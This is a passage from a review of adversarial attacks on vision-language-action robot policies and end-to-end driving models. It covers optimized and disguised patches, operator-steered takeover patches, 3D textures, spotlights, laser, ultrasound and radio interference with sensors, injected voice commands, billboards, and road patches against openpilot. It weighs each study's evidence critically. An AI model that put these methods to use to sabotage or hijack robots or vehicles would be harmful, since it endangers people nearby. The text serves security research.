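Long action chunks also slow a policy's reactions and make it worse at recovering from mistakes, as Kalra and colleagues mention. An arm that carries out 16 actions without taking a new observation cannot respond if the cup slips or someone reaches across the table. Zhang and colleagues expect little benefit from making chunks longer than stability requires. Long chunks also help an attacker who can corrupt only occasional frames, because one bad image produces 16 wrong actions instead of one.

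### Patches computed for a whole task

Most of the attacks described so far optimize a perturbation on recorded frames and treat each frame separately. An attack on the whole task would instead maximize the distance between the path the robot should have taken and the path it takes with the patch $p$ in view:

$$\max_p \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} D(x_t, \hat x_t), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = f\big(\hat x_t,\, \pi_\theta(g(\hat x_t) \oplus p)\big)$$

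Here $\oplus$ places the patch in the image, and $D$ is a distance between states. Solving this directly is hard because changing the patch alters the first action and therefore every later image, so the attacker has to differentiate through the physics as well as the policy. Using recorded frames avoids that problem, but they show only what the robot sees on its normal path. Once the patch has pushed the arm off that path, the attacker's data no longer match the scene, just as demonstrations no longer match what a cloned policy sees after it drifts. Yang and colleagues got around this for their textured sphere by running complete tasks and comparing the results, which took many trials.

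Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, gave the attacker much less information. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked OpenVLA in 2024. Their attacker sees only the first $K$ frames of a task ($K$ is between 10 and 40), together with the robot's actions and positions. The attacker must use this data to compute one fixed patch that disrupts the rest of the task. The simulated tasks have step limits of 220 to 520.

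The patch's location comes from the model's attention in the last frame seen. The method finds the block of three by three image tiles, 42 by 42 pixels in all, that receives the most attention from the words of the instruction. The content comes from an objective with two parts, both to be maximized:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n} d_{n,t}^{\,2} \;+\; 12\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos(\hat v_t, u^*)$$

In the first part, $d_{n,t}$ is the distance by which the patch shifts the center of attention for a noun $n$, such as "bowl", in frame $t$. The second part pushes the policy's predicted direction of movement, $\hat v_t$, toward a chosen direction $u^*$. To choose $u^*$, the method extends the hand's existing path in 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each extended path, and keeps the direction that produces the sharpest bend. It uses the sharpest bend because normal arm movements are smooth,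 so a sharp bend should take the arm far from its intended path.

Both parts stand in for the whole-task objective without predicting the robot's future states. The attack relies on an early push in a bad direction still doing harm later. The table shows failure rates for OpenVLA, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. The middle column gives the best of the three 2024 patches, recomputed from the same frames.

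| Frames seen | Best 2024 patch | Patch by Wang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.1% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 58.9% | 81.0% |
| 40 | 56.5% | 80.7% |

These rates include attempts that would have failed anyway. In the 2024 experiments, OpenVLA failed 23.5 percent of the time without a patch. With ten frames, the weakest of the older patches averaged 23.6 percent, so it probably had no effect. The older patches had caused failure rates of about 90 to 100 percent when their makers had full recordings and many hours of computation. Here they were limited to the same few frames and 50 updates as the new patch, which may not be enough for them.

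With 30 frames observed, the new patch's average fell to 64 percent without the attention part and to 67 percent without the direction part. Observing 40 frames brought no further gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that on shorter tasks, observing for longer leaves too little time for the patch to act. In their recorded examples, one of the older patches typically caused a brief deviation that the policy corrected, while the new patch kept redirecting the arm after each attempt to return.

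The paper calls the attacker's access grey-box, but the method needs the model's attention maps and gradients, which in practice means having its weights. Computing a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a high-end H100 processor, and printing it takes longer, so an attacker would more plausibly film the start of one attempt and put the patch in place before a later one.

Wang and colleagues tested printed patches with a ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA and viewed by an overhead camera. The patch was 18 centimeters square and mounted on a rigid support facing the camera. With the patch in view, the success rate for putting a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot fell from 72 to 12 percent. For moving a tiger from a red bowl to a gray one, it fell from 58 to 8 percent. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

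However, they report no trials with a blank or randomly patterned board. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a random patch nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, so some of the drop on the real arm may come from the unfamiliar object itself rather than the optimized pattern. The trials are still good evidence that a printed board can stop the robot from working.

### Taking over the robot

An attacker may also want to steer the robot to a particular place. A fixed perturbation works badly for this because small differences in each attempt add up and nothing corrects them. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin et al., June 2026) solves this by putting a person in the loop to correct them.

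The attacker uses the directional objective described earlier to compute four patches for a given policy, one each for forward, backward, left and right. In the standard setup, each patch takes about ten minutes to compute on a single A40 GPU. During the attack, an operator watches the robot and presses arrow keys. While a key is down, software adds the corresponding patch to every camera image. When the operator releases the key, the policy receives clean images again and resumes its task, though possibly from a position the demonstrations don't cover.

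Yin and colleagues tested this on four tasks:

- An agent on a flat surface pushes a T-shaped block.
- A simulated drone delivers a package.
- A simulated agent moves through a furnished room, seen from its own viewpoint.
- A real wheeled robot, an iRobot Create 3, drives along a corridor.

They trained diffusion and flow-matching policies for each one. The patches cover the middle 25 percent of the image and can change each pixel by up to 64/255, so the pattern is clearly visible but the scene still shows through. To measure directional success, they applied each patch to 300 images not used to compute it and counted how often the predicted movement shifted the intended way from the policy's output on the clean image. A patch with no consistent effect would score about 50 percent.

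| Task | Diffusion, standard sampler | Diffusion, faster sampler | Flow matching | Operator reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Drone | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| Simulated room | 65.8% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 40 of 40 |
| Real corridor | 75.5% | 74.5% | 97.3% | 40 of 40 |

For the last column, four researchers each made ten attempts per task to steer the robot to a marker that only they could see. They succeeded every time, even in the simulated room, where the patches shifted the movement the right way only about two times in three. Forty successes out of forty are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91 percent, and the operators were not new to the controls.

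The feedback loop that turns a small error into a failure also lets an attacker correct errors in the attack, so unreliable patches can give reliable control. Suppose that in each chunk a patch moves the robot one unit in the intended direction 70 percent of the time and one unit in the opposite direction otherwise. The average progress is 0.4 units per chunk, so covering 10 units takes about 25 chunks. An operator who can see the robot holds the key for that patch until the robot arrives, and presses another key if it strays. In a test on the block-pushing task, Yin and colleagues either held one patch in place for 150 steps or let a person switch between patches. In all four directions, sideways drift grew quickly with the fixed patch and stayed small when a person could switch.

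The policies for block pushing and the simulated room executed eight actions between observations. Chunks of that length did not prevent takeover, and Yin and colleagues did not test longer chunks.

Smaller patches gave much less control. On the block-pushing task, a patch covering 2.8 percent of the image shifted the movement in the intended direction 79 percent of the time, but the average shift was only 37 pixels in a workspace 512 pixels wide, and the operator could not steer with it. At 11 percent of the image, the operator could steer but found it difficult to complete the task. Full control required the 25 percent patch, which shifted the movement by an average of 146 pixels. Lowering the pixel limit to 16/255 at full size cut the shift to 13 pixels. Takeover is therefore far more demanding than sabotage, since fixed patterns at roughly that limit were enough to make the policies in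 Kalra and colleagues' study fail.

#### Why copying a target policy failed

Yin and colleagues tested a more conventional attack, in which a patch had to reproduce the policy's own actions toward a displaced goal. It never reached the attacker's goal in 40 attempts on each task.

The main reason is that the policy could not supply useful targets. All the block-pushing demonstrations have the same goal position, and the trained policy largely ignored where the goal appeared. When the researchers moved the goal in four directions and ran the policy without a patch, it failed all 40 attempts, and its actions were nearly the same whichever way the goal had moved. Patches for "left" and "right" therefore had almost identical target actions. Rewarding movement in a given direction avoids this because the attacker doesn't need an example of the policy performing the new task.

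Drift is the second reason. Even a good patch, chosen in advance and held in place, lets errors accumulate over a long task.

Comparing 0 of 40 with 40 of 40 is not entirely fair, because only the takeover attack had a human operator. The failed attack also took its target actions from the attacked policy itself. An attacker could instead record a person performing the new task, or train a second policy to do it, and optimize patches to match those actions. Yin and colleagues did not test either option.

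#### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the policy's weights to compute the patches, recorded images from the same setting, a live view of the robot, and the ability to alter the camera stream while the robot is running. Yin and colleagues inserted all the patches digitally. Even with the physical robot, the camera recorded an ordinary corridor and software added the patch before the image reached the policy.

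Rewriting camera frames on a robot's network requires access that is hard to get, and an intruder who has it may also be able to send commands to the motors, which would be simpler. Takeover through images is most useful where the controls are better protected than the camera, or where someone monitors the commands for tampering. The commands still come from the genuine policy, and each short movement can look like ordinary driving even when no demonstrator would choose the overall route.

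The corridor robot also had a laser scanner, separate from the policy's inputs, that could trigger an emergency stop. Such a safeguard could prevent some collisions during a takeover, but it would not keep the robot from driving through open space to the wrong place.

Yin and colleagues leave physical patches to future work. A printed pattern would change in size and angle in the camera's view as the robot moved, and the operator could not switch it. Steering the robot through its camera would probably require a screen or projector that kept a large pattern in view while it drove.

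## Patches and sensor interference against physical robots

Most of the attacks described so far change the image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker without access to the robot's computer has to change the room or the signals that reach the sensors instead. An attack that works this way is called physically realizable. A printed patch, for example, has to work despite the printer's limited range of colors, changes in lighting, distance and viewing angle, objects that partly cover it, the camera's automatic exposure, and the robot's own motion. Liu and colleagues list most of these conditions in their survey and conclude that real-world testing lags behind digital testing.

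Threats labeled "physical" are not always tested in the physical world. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) counts blur, random noise and brightness changes as physical threats but applies them to the digital image. For example, it changes brightness by multiplying every pixel by a number between 0 and 2. This tests how well a policy performs on degraded images, but not whether anyone could cause the degradation with an object or a lamp.

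### Optimizing over random transformations

An attacker can't know exactly how a printed patch will look to the camera, so the usual method optimizes the patch for many possible appearances at once. Let $T$ be a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness, and let $C$ be the operation that pastes the transformed patch into a recorded frame $o_i$. The attacker solves

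$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{i,\,T}\Big[L\big(\pi_\theta(C(o_i,\, T(p))),\, a_i\big)\Big]$$

with the same loop as for a universal perturbation, but with three changes:

1. For each frame in the batch, draw a new angle, size, position, brightness and blur, and apply them to the patch before pasting it in.
2. Trace the loss back through the transformation as well as the policy, to the pixels of the original patch.
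3. After each update, clip the patch's colors to a range that a printer can produce.

Averaging over many transformations removes details that work only in perfect alignment. Suppose a patch works through vertical stripes, alternately bright and dark and each $w$ pixels wide. If the stripes appear one pixel to the side, one pixel column in each stripe now pushes the wrong way, and the remaining share of the effect is

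$$1 - \frac{2}{w}$$

After a small shift, stripes ten pixels wide keep 80 percent of their effect, stripes two pixels wide lose all of it, and stripes one pixel wide push the policy in the opposite direction. Random shifts during optimization therefore favor coarse patterns. The resulting pattern has a weaker effect in any single view, and it isn't protected against conditions left out of the random draws.

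### Trials on a UR10e arm

The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues used only random rotations and shears, which slant the patch sideways, and did not vary brightness, color or distance. They then tested a patch on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a single webcam fixed at shoulder height. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack succeeded just over 43 percent of the time. With that many trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 53 percent. Successful attacks made the arm move erratically, which Wang and colleagues consider a danger to people nearby.

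In simulation, the same kind of patch had caused failure in 100 percent of attempts. Wang and colleagues also computed a patch from BridgeData V2, a large collection of real-robot recordings, and it too caused failure every time when they pasted it digitally into the simulated scenes. The use of real recordings therefore does not explain the lower failure rate on the physical robot. The more likely causes are printing, lighting and viewing distance, none of which the optimization covered, or differences between the UR10e setup and the robots in the recordings.

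The two figures may also measure different things. The simulated failure rate includes attempts that would have failed anyway. For the real arm, the main paper gives no failure rate without a patch or with a random one, so the patch itself may have added less than 43 points to the failure rate.

Pasting the patch digitally into the real robot's camera stream would help separate these causes. If the arm then failed nearly every time, the cause would be the printed patch's appearance. Liu and colleagues recommend this sort of test between simulation and full trials on a robot. The printed patches tested on a ROKAE arm in 2026 did more damage, which suggests that 43 percent is not the upper limit.

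### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Many adversarial patches look like colorful noise, so someone clearing the table might throw them away. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DURA, a method for making patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Each patch pushes the robot toward an action the attacker has chosen, such as staying still or moving forward.

DURA uses an image generator that represents pictures as compressed lists of numbers, called latents, and creates them by removing noise. It starts with a normal picture, adds noise to its latent, and removes the noise again in small steps. At each step $t$, it pulls the latent $z_t$ slightly toward the latent $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ from a run without any attack, then nudges the result toward the target action:

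$$z_{t-1} = \mathrm{Denoise}\big(0.8\, z_t + 0.2\, z_t^{\text{clean}}\big) - s\, g_t$$

Here $s$ is the step size, and $g_t$ is the direction in which the policy's action gets further from the target. With the policy's weights, the attacker computes $g_t$ by backpropagation. Without them, the attacker tries $K$ random variations $\epsilon_k$ of the latent, shows the policy each resulting patch, and records how far the action is from the target:

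$$g_t = \frac{c_t}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - b)\,\epsilon_k$$

$L_k$ is the loss for variation $k$, $b$ is a baseline that reduces random error, and $c_t$ is a scaling factor. Variations that raise the loss get more weight, and the update moves away from them.

Han and colleagues tested the patches on simulated tasks. The table gives average failure rates.

| Policy and source of the patch | No patch | Ordinary picture | White-box patch | Black-box patch |
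|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated recordings | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA, real recordings | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 79.3% |
| π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |

The paper labels the second row "physical", but those results also come from simulation. An ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points, so part of a patch's effect comes from having anything new in view. The share of steps that matched the target action is better evidence than the failure rate that a patch controls the policy's actions. For OpenVLA, this share rose from 25 percent without a patch to 82 percent with the white-box patch and 67 percent with the black-box one.

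The black-box attack requires many queries and direct access to the policy's inputs and outputs. At its default setting, it makes 100 updates with 2,048 variations each, or 204,800 queries for one patch. At five queries a second, that would take more than 11 hours. With only 128 variations per update, the policy's failure rate in one test fell from 100 to 49 percent. The attacker also has to submit edited images and read the resulting actions, which is possible if the policy is offered as an online service but not if the attacker is only standing near a robot.

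A patch's size limits how far from the camera it can work. In white-box tests on one group of tasks, patches covering 5 percent of the image caused failure 99 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for patches covering 2 percent. At 1 percent or less, the effect was modest. An object's apparent area shrinks with the square of its distance, so a patch that covers 5 percent of the image covers only about 2 percent from 1.6 times as far away. Each patch was optimized for the size at which it was tested, so one that appears smaller than intended would probably cause fewer failures than these figures suggest.

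Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real Franka arm while it was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This sequence strongly suggests that the patch caused the stops, and a demonstrator would have no reason to freeze because of a picture on the table. However, the paper does not report the number of trials or any test with an ordinary picture, so the arm might freeze at any unfamiliar object. Han and colleagues judged how natural the patches look with six image-quality measures rather than by asking people.

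### Textures on three-dimensional objects

A flat patch looks narrower from the side and disappears from behind. An adversarial texture covers the surface of an object, so some of it stays visible as the object turns or a wrist camera moves around it. Gradients would show the attacker how each point on the surface affects the policy, but common robot simulators don't provide them. The textured-sphere attack described earlier searched without gradients, which took many complete trials.

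Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, use two renderers instead. The robot simulator draws the whole scene, while a second, differentiable renderer draws only the target object with the same position, camera and lighting. If $m_t$ marks the object's pixels at step $t$, the combined image is

$$O_t = m_t \odot x_t^{\text{object}}(\text{texture}) + (1-m_t)\odot x_t^{\text{scene}}$$

Gradients can now flow from the policy's action back to the texture. The attack averages over several camera views and gives more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. For each frame, it measures how fast the image features are changing and how abruptly that speed changes, scales both to the range 0 to 1, and takes the larger as the frame's score $s_t$. Each frame's weight is proportional to $e^{s_t/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.5$, a frame with a score of 1 counts about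 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 0.

The method also assigns one color to each corner of the object's mesh and blends the colors in between. This rules out very fine patterns, which are the first to disappear when the camera moves. The highest reported failure rate from experiments in simulation and on a real robot is 96.7 percent. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the attack as simulated but physically realizable.

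*UniTexture* (2026) optimizes a single texture for a set of tasks. The attacker may repaint one object but can't change the instruction, the camera or anything else in the scene. Each recorded frame comes with the object's position and the camera's settings, so the method can draw the same texture correctly in every frame. A repainted object left on a workbench could affect many tasks without further changes.

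*RefCloth* (2026) uses a patterned tablecloth, which both the main camera and the wrist camera see during most of a task. It optimizes the pattern on OpenVLA-OFT and tests it on π0 and π0.5 across 40 tasks. The main tests, run in simulation, include both a plain cloth and a bare table to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the table. Trials on real arms would benefit from the same comparison.

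### Spotlights

Lighting can also make a policy fail, even when every object in the room is ordinary. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) searches for the most harmful setting of a single spotlight. The attacker chooses the light's color, intensity, height and beam width, but can't change them once the robot is running. The black-box search tries 300 settings. It runs simulated tasks under each one, scores it by how far the arm strays and whether the task fails, and uses the scores to choose the next.

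In simulation, the best spotlight settings reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, to zero on all three groups of tasks. Random spotlights caused most of the drop, though. On one group, success fell from 81.2 percent in normal light to 15.4 percent under random spotlights, so optimization could account for only the remaining 15.4 points. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that these models' poor generalization to new conditions matters more than any special vulnerability to optimized attacks. Optimization did make the failures more dangerous. On the same group, the arm strayed an average of 22.3 centimeters from its normal path under the optimized light, compared with 12.0 centimeters under random lights.

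They then tested the attack on a real SO-101, an inexpensive six-jointed arm, with automatic exposure and white balance turned on. The robot had to put a red ball into a black bin, with 40 trials in each condition. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 67.5 percent to zero, and π0.5's fell from 77.5 to 25 percent. The researchers took several candidate lights from the simulator and kept the one that worked best on the real arm. They didn't test random spotlights on the arm, so a light chosen without any search might have done nearly as well. A human demonstrator could presumably still see the ball and the bin, and so wouldn't fail the way the policies did.

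### Signals aimed at cameras and microphones

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested eight such attacks on four VLA models. They are a different group from the Lu and colleagues who made the UPA-RFAS patch. Six of the attacks target cameras:

- **Laser blinding** floods the image sensor with light.
- **Light projection** adds a false image to the scene or the lens.
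- **Laser color strips** exploit the way many cameras read an image row by row. A laser that flashes during the readout colors only some of the rows.
- **Electromagnetic color strips** come from radio interference with the connection that carries the image. The camera system drops damaged rows and then decodes the colors of later rows incorrectly.
- **Electromagnetic truncation** uses similar interference to make the system join parts of different frames.
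- **Ultrasound blur** shakes the motion sensor used for image stabilization. The camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture.

The other two attacks target the microphone that receives spoken instructions. Loud ultrasound can drown out the instruction, and a modulated laser or ultrasound signal can add words that people in the room do not hear. In these tests, the added words were a command to ignore the original instruction and not move.

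None of these attacks requires knowledge of the policy. The researchers chose the attack settings by testing different strengths in simulation, rather than optimizing a pattern against the policy. They first imitated the signals with image and sound processing, then aimed real equipment at a Franka arm doing a block-moving task. The table compares success rates for two of the models. The simulated figures are averages over four groups of tasks at the strongest camera setting, and each real result comes from ten attempts.

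| Attack | π0, simulated signal | π0, real signal | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated signal | OpenVLA-OFT, real signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 97% | 8/10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0/10 | 48% | 0/10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1/10 | 93% | 1/10 |
| Electromagnetic color strips | 93% | 6/10 | 96% | 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 76% | 0/10 | 66% | 0/10 |
| Laser color strips | 76% | 3/10 | 83% | 0/10 |
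| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1/10 | 45% | 0/10 |
| Drowned-out instruction | 18% | 0/10 | 62% | 7/10 |
| Added words | 78% | 9/10 | 2% | 0/10 |

Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and real results as strongly aligned. That is fair for the microphone attacks, but the real camera attacks were far more damaging than the simulated ones. Light projection barely affected either model in simulation but stopped both on the real arm. The real signals may have distorted the image more than the simulated ones did, and the models may also have been more fragile on the real task, for which they had only an hour of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' patch did more damage in simulation than in reality, so simulation can either overestimate or underestimate a physical attack. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since zero successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31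 percent.

During the real attacks, the gripper sometimes opened and dropped its object, and the arm hit things, grasped the wrong object or moved erratically. Blinding the camera differs from a faint perturbation because a person watching the feed would also lose sight of the scene. That person would presumably stop, so a policy that keeps moving is still outside the range of human behavior. A robot that stands still after words are added to its instruction has failed its task but stayed within that range, since a person given the same instruction might well stand still too.

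### False joint and position readings

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, note that some VLA models use only images, while others also rely on joint or hand positions. A false position reading could plausibly do serious harm. If the hand's reported position is 3 centimeters too far left, a policy that trusts the reading may reach 3 centimeters too far right.

There is little direct evidence about attacks that falsify a robot's joint readings. Only 4 of the 58 attack records collected by Liu and colleagues involve the robot's state or its internal model of the world. Two of these attacks plant a hidden trigger during training, one injects instructions through text, speech and sensor readings, and one targets a model that predicts future scenes. None alters the joint readings of a policy trained on clean demonstrations. Lu and colleagues attribute OpenVLA-OFT's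 better resistance to camera attacks partly to its use of the robot's own state, which suggests that an attacker might gain by falsifying the camera images and state readings together.

### What an attacker would need

Placing a patch, an object or a lamp requires only brief access to the room, but designing the attack usually requires much more. The patches by Wang and colleagues, the white-box version of DURA and the Tex3D textures all need gradients from the policy. Public weights are less useful for this if a company has fine-tuned the model on its own recordings. The black-box version of DURA doesn't need the weights, but it needs a very large number of queries. The spotlight search needs a simulator and a similar policy, and its final step used the real robot.

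An attacker can interfere with a sensor without using any model, but needs equipment. A laser must have a clear path to the lens, and radio interference must be strong enough at the camera's connection. But the attacker can switch the signal on at a critical moment and leave nothing behind.

Several demonstrations of simple sabotage meet the practical conditions. Printed patches, a fixed spotlight and real sensor signals have all stopped physical robots without changing the robot's software. The spotlight and sensor attacks come closest to what an outsider could do, because neither needs the policy's weights. There is much less evidence for steering a robot to a place the attacker chooses. DURA's printed patch could hold an arm still or push it forward. The takeover attack guided a real robot along a corridor, but it used software to insert its patches into the camera stream.

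## Attacks on driving policies learned from human drivers

Public roads are easier for attackers to reach than robotics laboratories. Billboards, road surfaces and other vehicles appear in a driving policy's camera images. A wrong steering angle can put a car in the oncoming lane within seconds. For safety, researchers have run most driving attacks in simulators or on recorded video.

### Billboards and painted lines

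The early targets were steering networks, which turn each camera image directly into a steering angle. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) attacked four of them. Three followed Nvidia's DAVE design, and the fourth came from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The Udacity dataset pairs 101,396 road images with the steering wheel angle a human driver chose at each moment, so a network trained on it is a behavior-cloned policy, learned by direct regression.

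The attacker in this scenario rents a roadside billboard and chooses the picture on it. One picture has to mislead the network in every frame as the car approaches, so the method optimizes it over whole videos:

1. Drive past a plain billboard with marked corners and record the trip. The corners show where the billboard is in each frame, and its known color shows how the light and camera alter colors.
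2. For each frame, find the billboard pixels that affect the steering most, and propose changes only to those. This reduces conflicts between frames.
3. Combine the proposals and move the colors toward ones that a printer can produce.
4. Keep the new picture if it raises the total steering error, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search can escape a dead end.

The average steering error reached 41.93 degrees in the worst case when the billboard picture was pasted digitally into seven recorded scenes. One DAVE variant was less affected, with average errors between 0.44 and 25.01 degrees. Zhou and colleagues credit its dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of the network, and its training on images cropped to the pavement. The cropping seems the likelier cause, because dropout normally stops when training ends and a network that has learned to steer by the pavement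 should be less sensitive to a billboard.

They then printed the pictures on a 6-by-4-foot board and drove past it at 20 miles per hour. The table compares the average steering error predicted from the training videos with the error on the new video.

| Weather and direction | Predicted error | Error with printed billboard | Frames with errors above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
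| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

The printed billboards kept between 32 and 77 percent of the predicted effect. The steering outputs are far outside what a demonstrator would do, since drivers regularly pass strange advertisements without turning the wheel 26 degrees. However, a person drove the car straight along the road, and the network only processed the video. Its errors never moved the car, so it was never tested on the view from a car that had begun to swerve.

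*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks while the targeted network controlled the car. The researchers painted black lines on roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The lines looked like skid marks, which human drivers would ignore. The main network they attacked had learned from human demonstrations in the simulator and received a command, such as "turn left", along with each image.

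The method placed one line or a parallel pair on the road and tested different positions, angles and gaps in a simulator. Some patterns sent the car into the opposite lane, off the road or into a collision. Right-hand bends were the easiest to attack, and straight roads were among the hardest.

To find out why, Boloor and colleagues reconstructed the parts of the image that most strongly activated the network. On a right-hand bend, the painted lines activated the network much as the barrier on a left-hand bend does, and the car steered sharply left. The demonstrators had steered this way too, but on left-hand bends. The lines caused even worse failures in a model trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards instead of demonstrations, so imitation is not the only source of this weakness.

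*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, allowed two lines at independent angles. Testing every combination would have taken about 45 days for each driving scenario, so the researchers used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next pattern. The table shows how often the optimized patterns caused a collision or put the car in the opposite lane, for each optimization objective.

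| Quantity maximized | Collision, right bend | Collision, straight road | Opposite lane, left bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in one direction, summed | 9.5% | 0% | 81.8% |
| Distance from the normal path | 24.0% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Absolute change in steering, summed | 95.2% | 7.5% | 99.8% |

The simple sum of steering angles worked poorly because the driving model had been trained with randomly shifted starting positions and steered back after swerving. A 20-degree left turn followed by a 20-degree right turn adds up to zero, while the absolute changes add up to 40. The percentages are based on patterns that the search selected, so they don't measure the chance that a random skid mark would cause a crash.

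Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different route through an intersection without breaking any traffic rule. When the car was supposed to turn right, they made it drive straight in 25.9 percent of attempts, but turn left in only 1.4 percent. They never succeeded in making a car turn left when it was supposed to go straight. A successful hijack looks like normal driving to anyone who doesn't know the route, but a demonstrator told to turn right would not drive straight.

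### From a steering error to a lane departure

Zhou and colleagues estimate how far a wrong steering angle moves a car sideways before the next decision. If $v$ is the speed, $i$ the time between decisions, $\alpha$ the correct angle and $\alpha'$ the wrong one, the distance is

$$d = v \cdot i \cdot \sin(\alpha' - \alpha)$$

At 20 meters per second, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, a 10-degree error gives

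$$20 \times 0.1 \times \sin 10^\circ \approx 0.35 \text{ meters}$$

Three such decisions in a row would move the car by more than a meter. The 19.8-degree threshold in the billboard test comes from the same formula. At 20 miles per hour, an error that large would move the car one meter sideways in a third of a second.

The formula is correct for a car that already points 10 degrees away from its lane. It exaggerates the effect of a sudden 10-degree error at the steering wheel, because the front wheels turn by only a fraction of that angle and the car then needs time to change direction. For a small, constant steering error, the sideways distance grows with the square of time:

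$$y \approx \frac{v^2 \tan\varphi}{2L}\, t^2$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle of the front wheels and $L$ is the distance between the axles. Suppose the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel, and the axles are 2.7 meters apart. At 20 meters per second, a 10-degree error at the steering wheel moves the car sideways about 0.9 centimeters in the first 0.1 seconds and 86 centimeters in the first second. The simpler formula would give 3.5 meters after ten decisions.

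Driver-assistance systems may also limit how quickly the wheel turns. In the cars studied in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the limit was 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one attacked frame led to a command to turn the wheel 90 degrees, it could turn only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. At 45 miles per hour, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. An attacker therefore has to keep the error in the same direction over many frames, which is easiest with an object that stays in view.

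### Dirty patches on the road

The Dirty Road Patch attack uses a large patch that looks like a stained road repair. *Dirty Road Can Attack* tests it on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in many ordinary cars. In the version tested, a neural network located the lane lines, and conventional control software planned a path between them and calculated the steering. The driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

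Steering software of this kind is hard to differentiate, so the attack aims at the planned path. Its objective rewards bending the path at every point along its length. A wrong turn also changes what the camera sees next, and the method accounts for this without a full simulator:

1. Record one normal drive along the target road.
2. Convert each frame to a view from above and insert the patch.
3. Use the steering produced by the attacked system and a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the car would be in the next frame.
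4. Shift and rotate the next recorded frame to match that position, then convert it back to the driver's view.
5. Repeat to the end of the recording, update the patch, and start again.

The patch may contain only shades of gray. It must preserve any lane lines it covers, and its stains must be darker than those lines. These limits are meant to keep the real lane clear to a human driver.

The researchers tested the attack on 40 recorded drives, once to the left and once to the right, for 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car moved far enough to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. The required distance was 0.735 meters on highways and 0.285 meters on local roads. The faintest patches succeeded in 97.5 percent of scenarios, after an average of 0.903 seconds. Two versions with more visible patches succeeded every time, after about 0.89 seconds.

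Predicting the car's changing position made a large difference. The table compares the attack's success rate with those of two alternatives. One is a patch optimized for random views around a single frame, and the other is the best of many possible straight white lines within the same area.

| Length of patch area | Dirty road patch | Patch for random views | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
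| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

In a study with 100 participants, fewer than 25 percent chose to take over before the patch began to affect the car, even with the most visible version. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15 percent did when shown the road 2.5 seconds before the attack would succeed.

In separate physical tests at one-twelfth scale, the researchers printed a road and a patch on paper and filmed them with openpilot's camera device. With the patch, the system commanded a 24.5-degree turn to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the optimization predicted. Without the patch, it commanded 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect persisted at 12 light levels, from about sunset to an overcast midday.

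They also drove a real Toyota Camry at about 28 miles per hour on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They inserted false lane-detection results from a simulated attack into openpilot rather than laying a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attempts with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Automatic emergency braking never engaged. A collision warning sounded five times, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. A printed patch misled the detector in the test with the model, and false detections caused collisions in the test with the car, but no single test covered the whole sequence from patch to collision.

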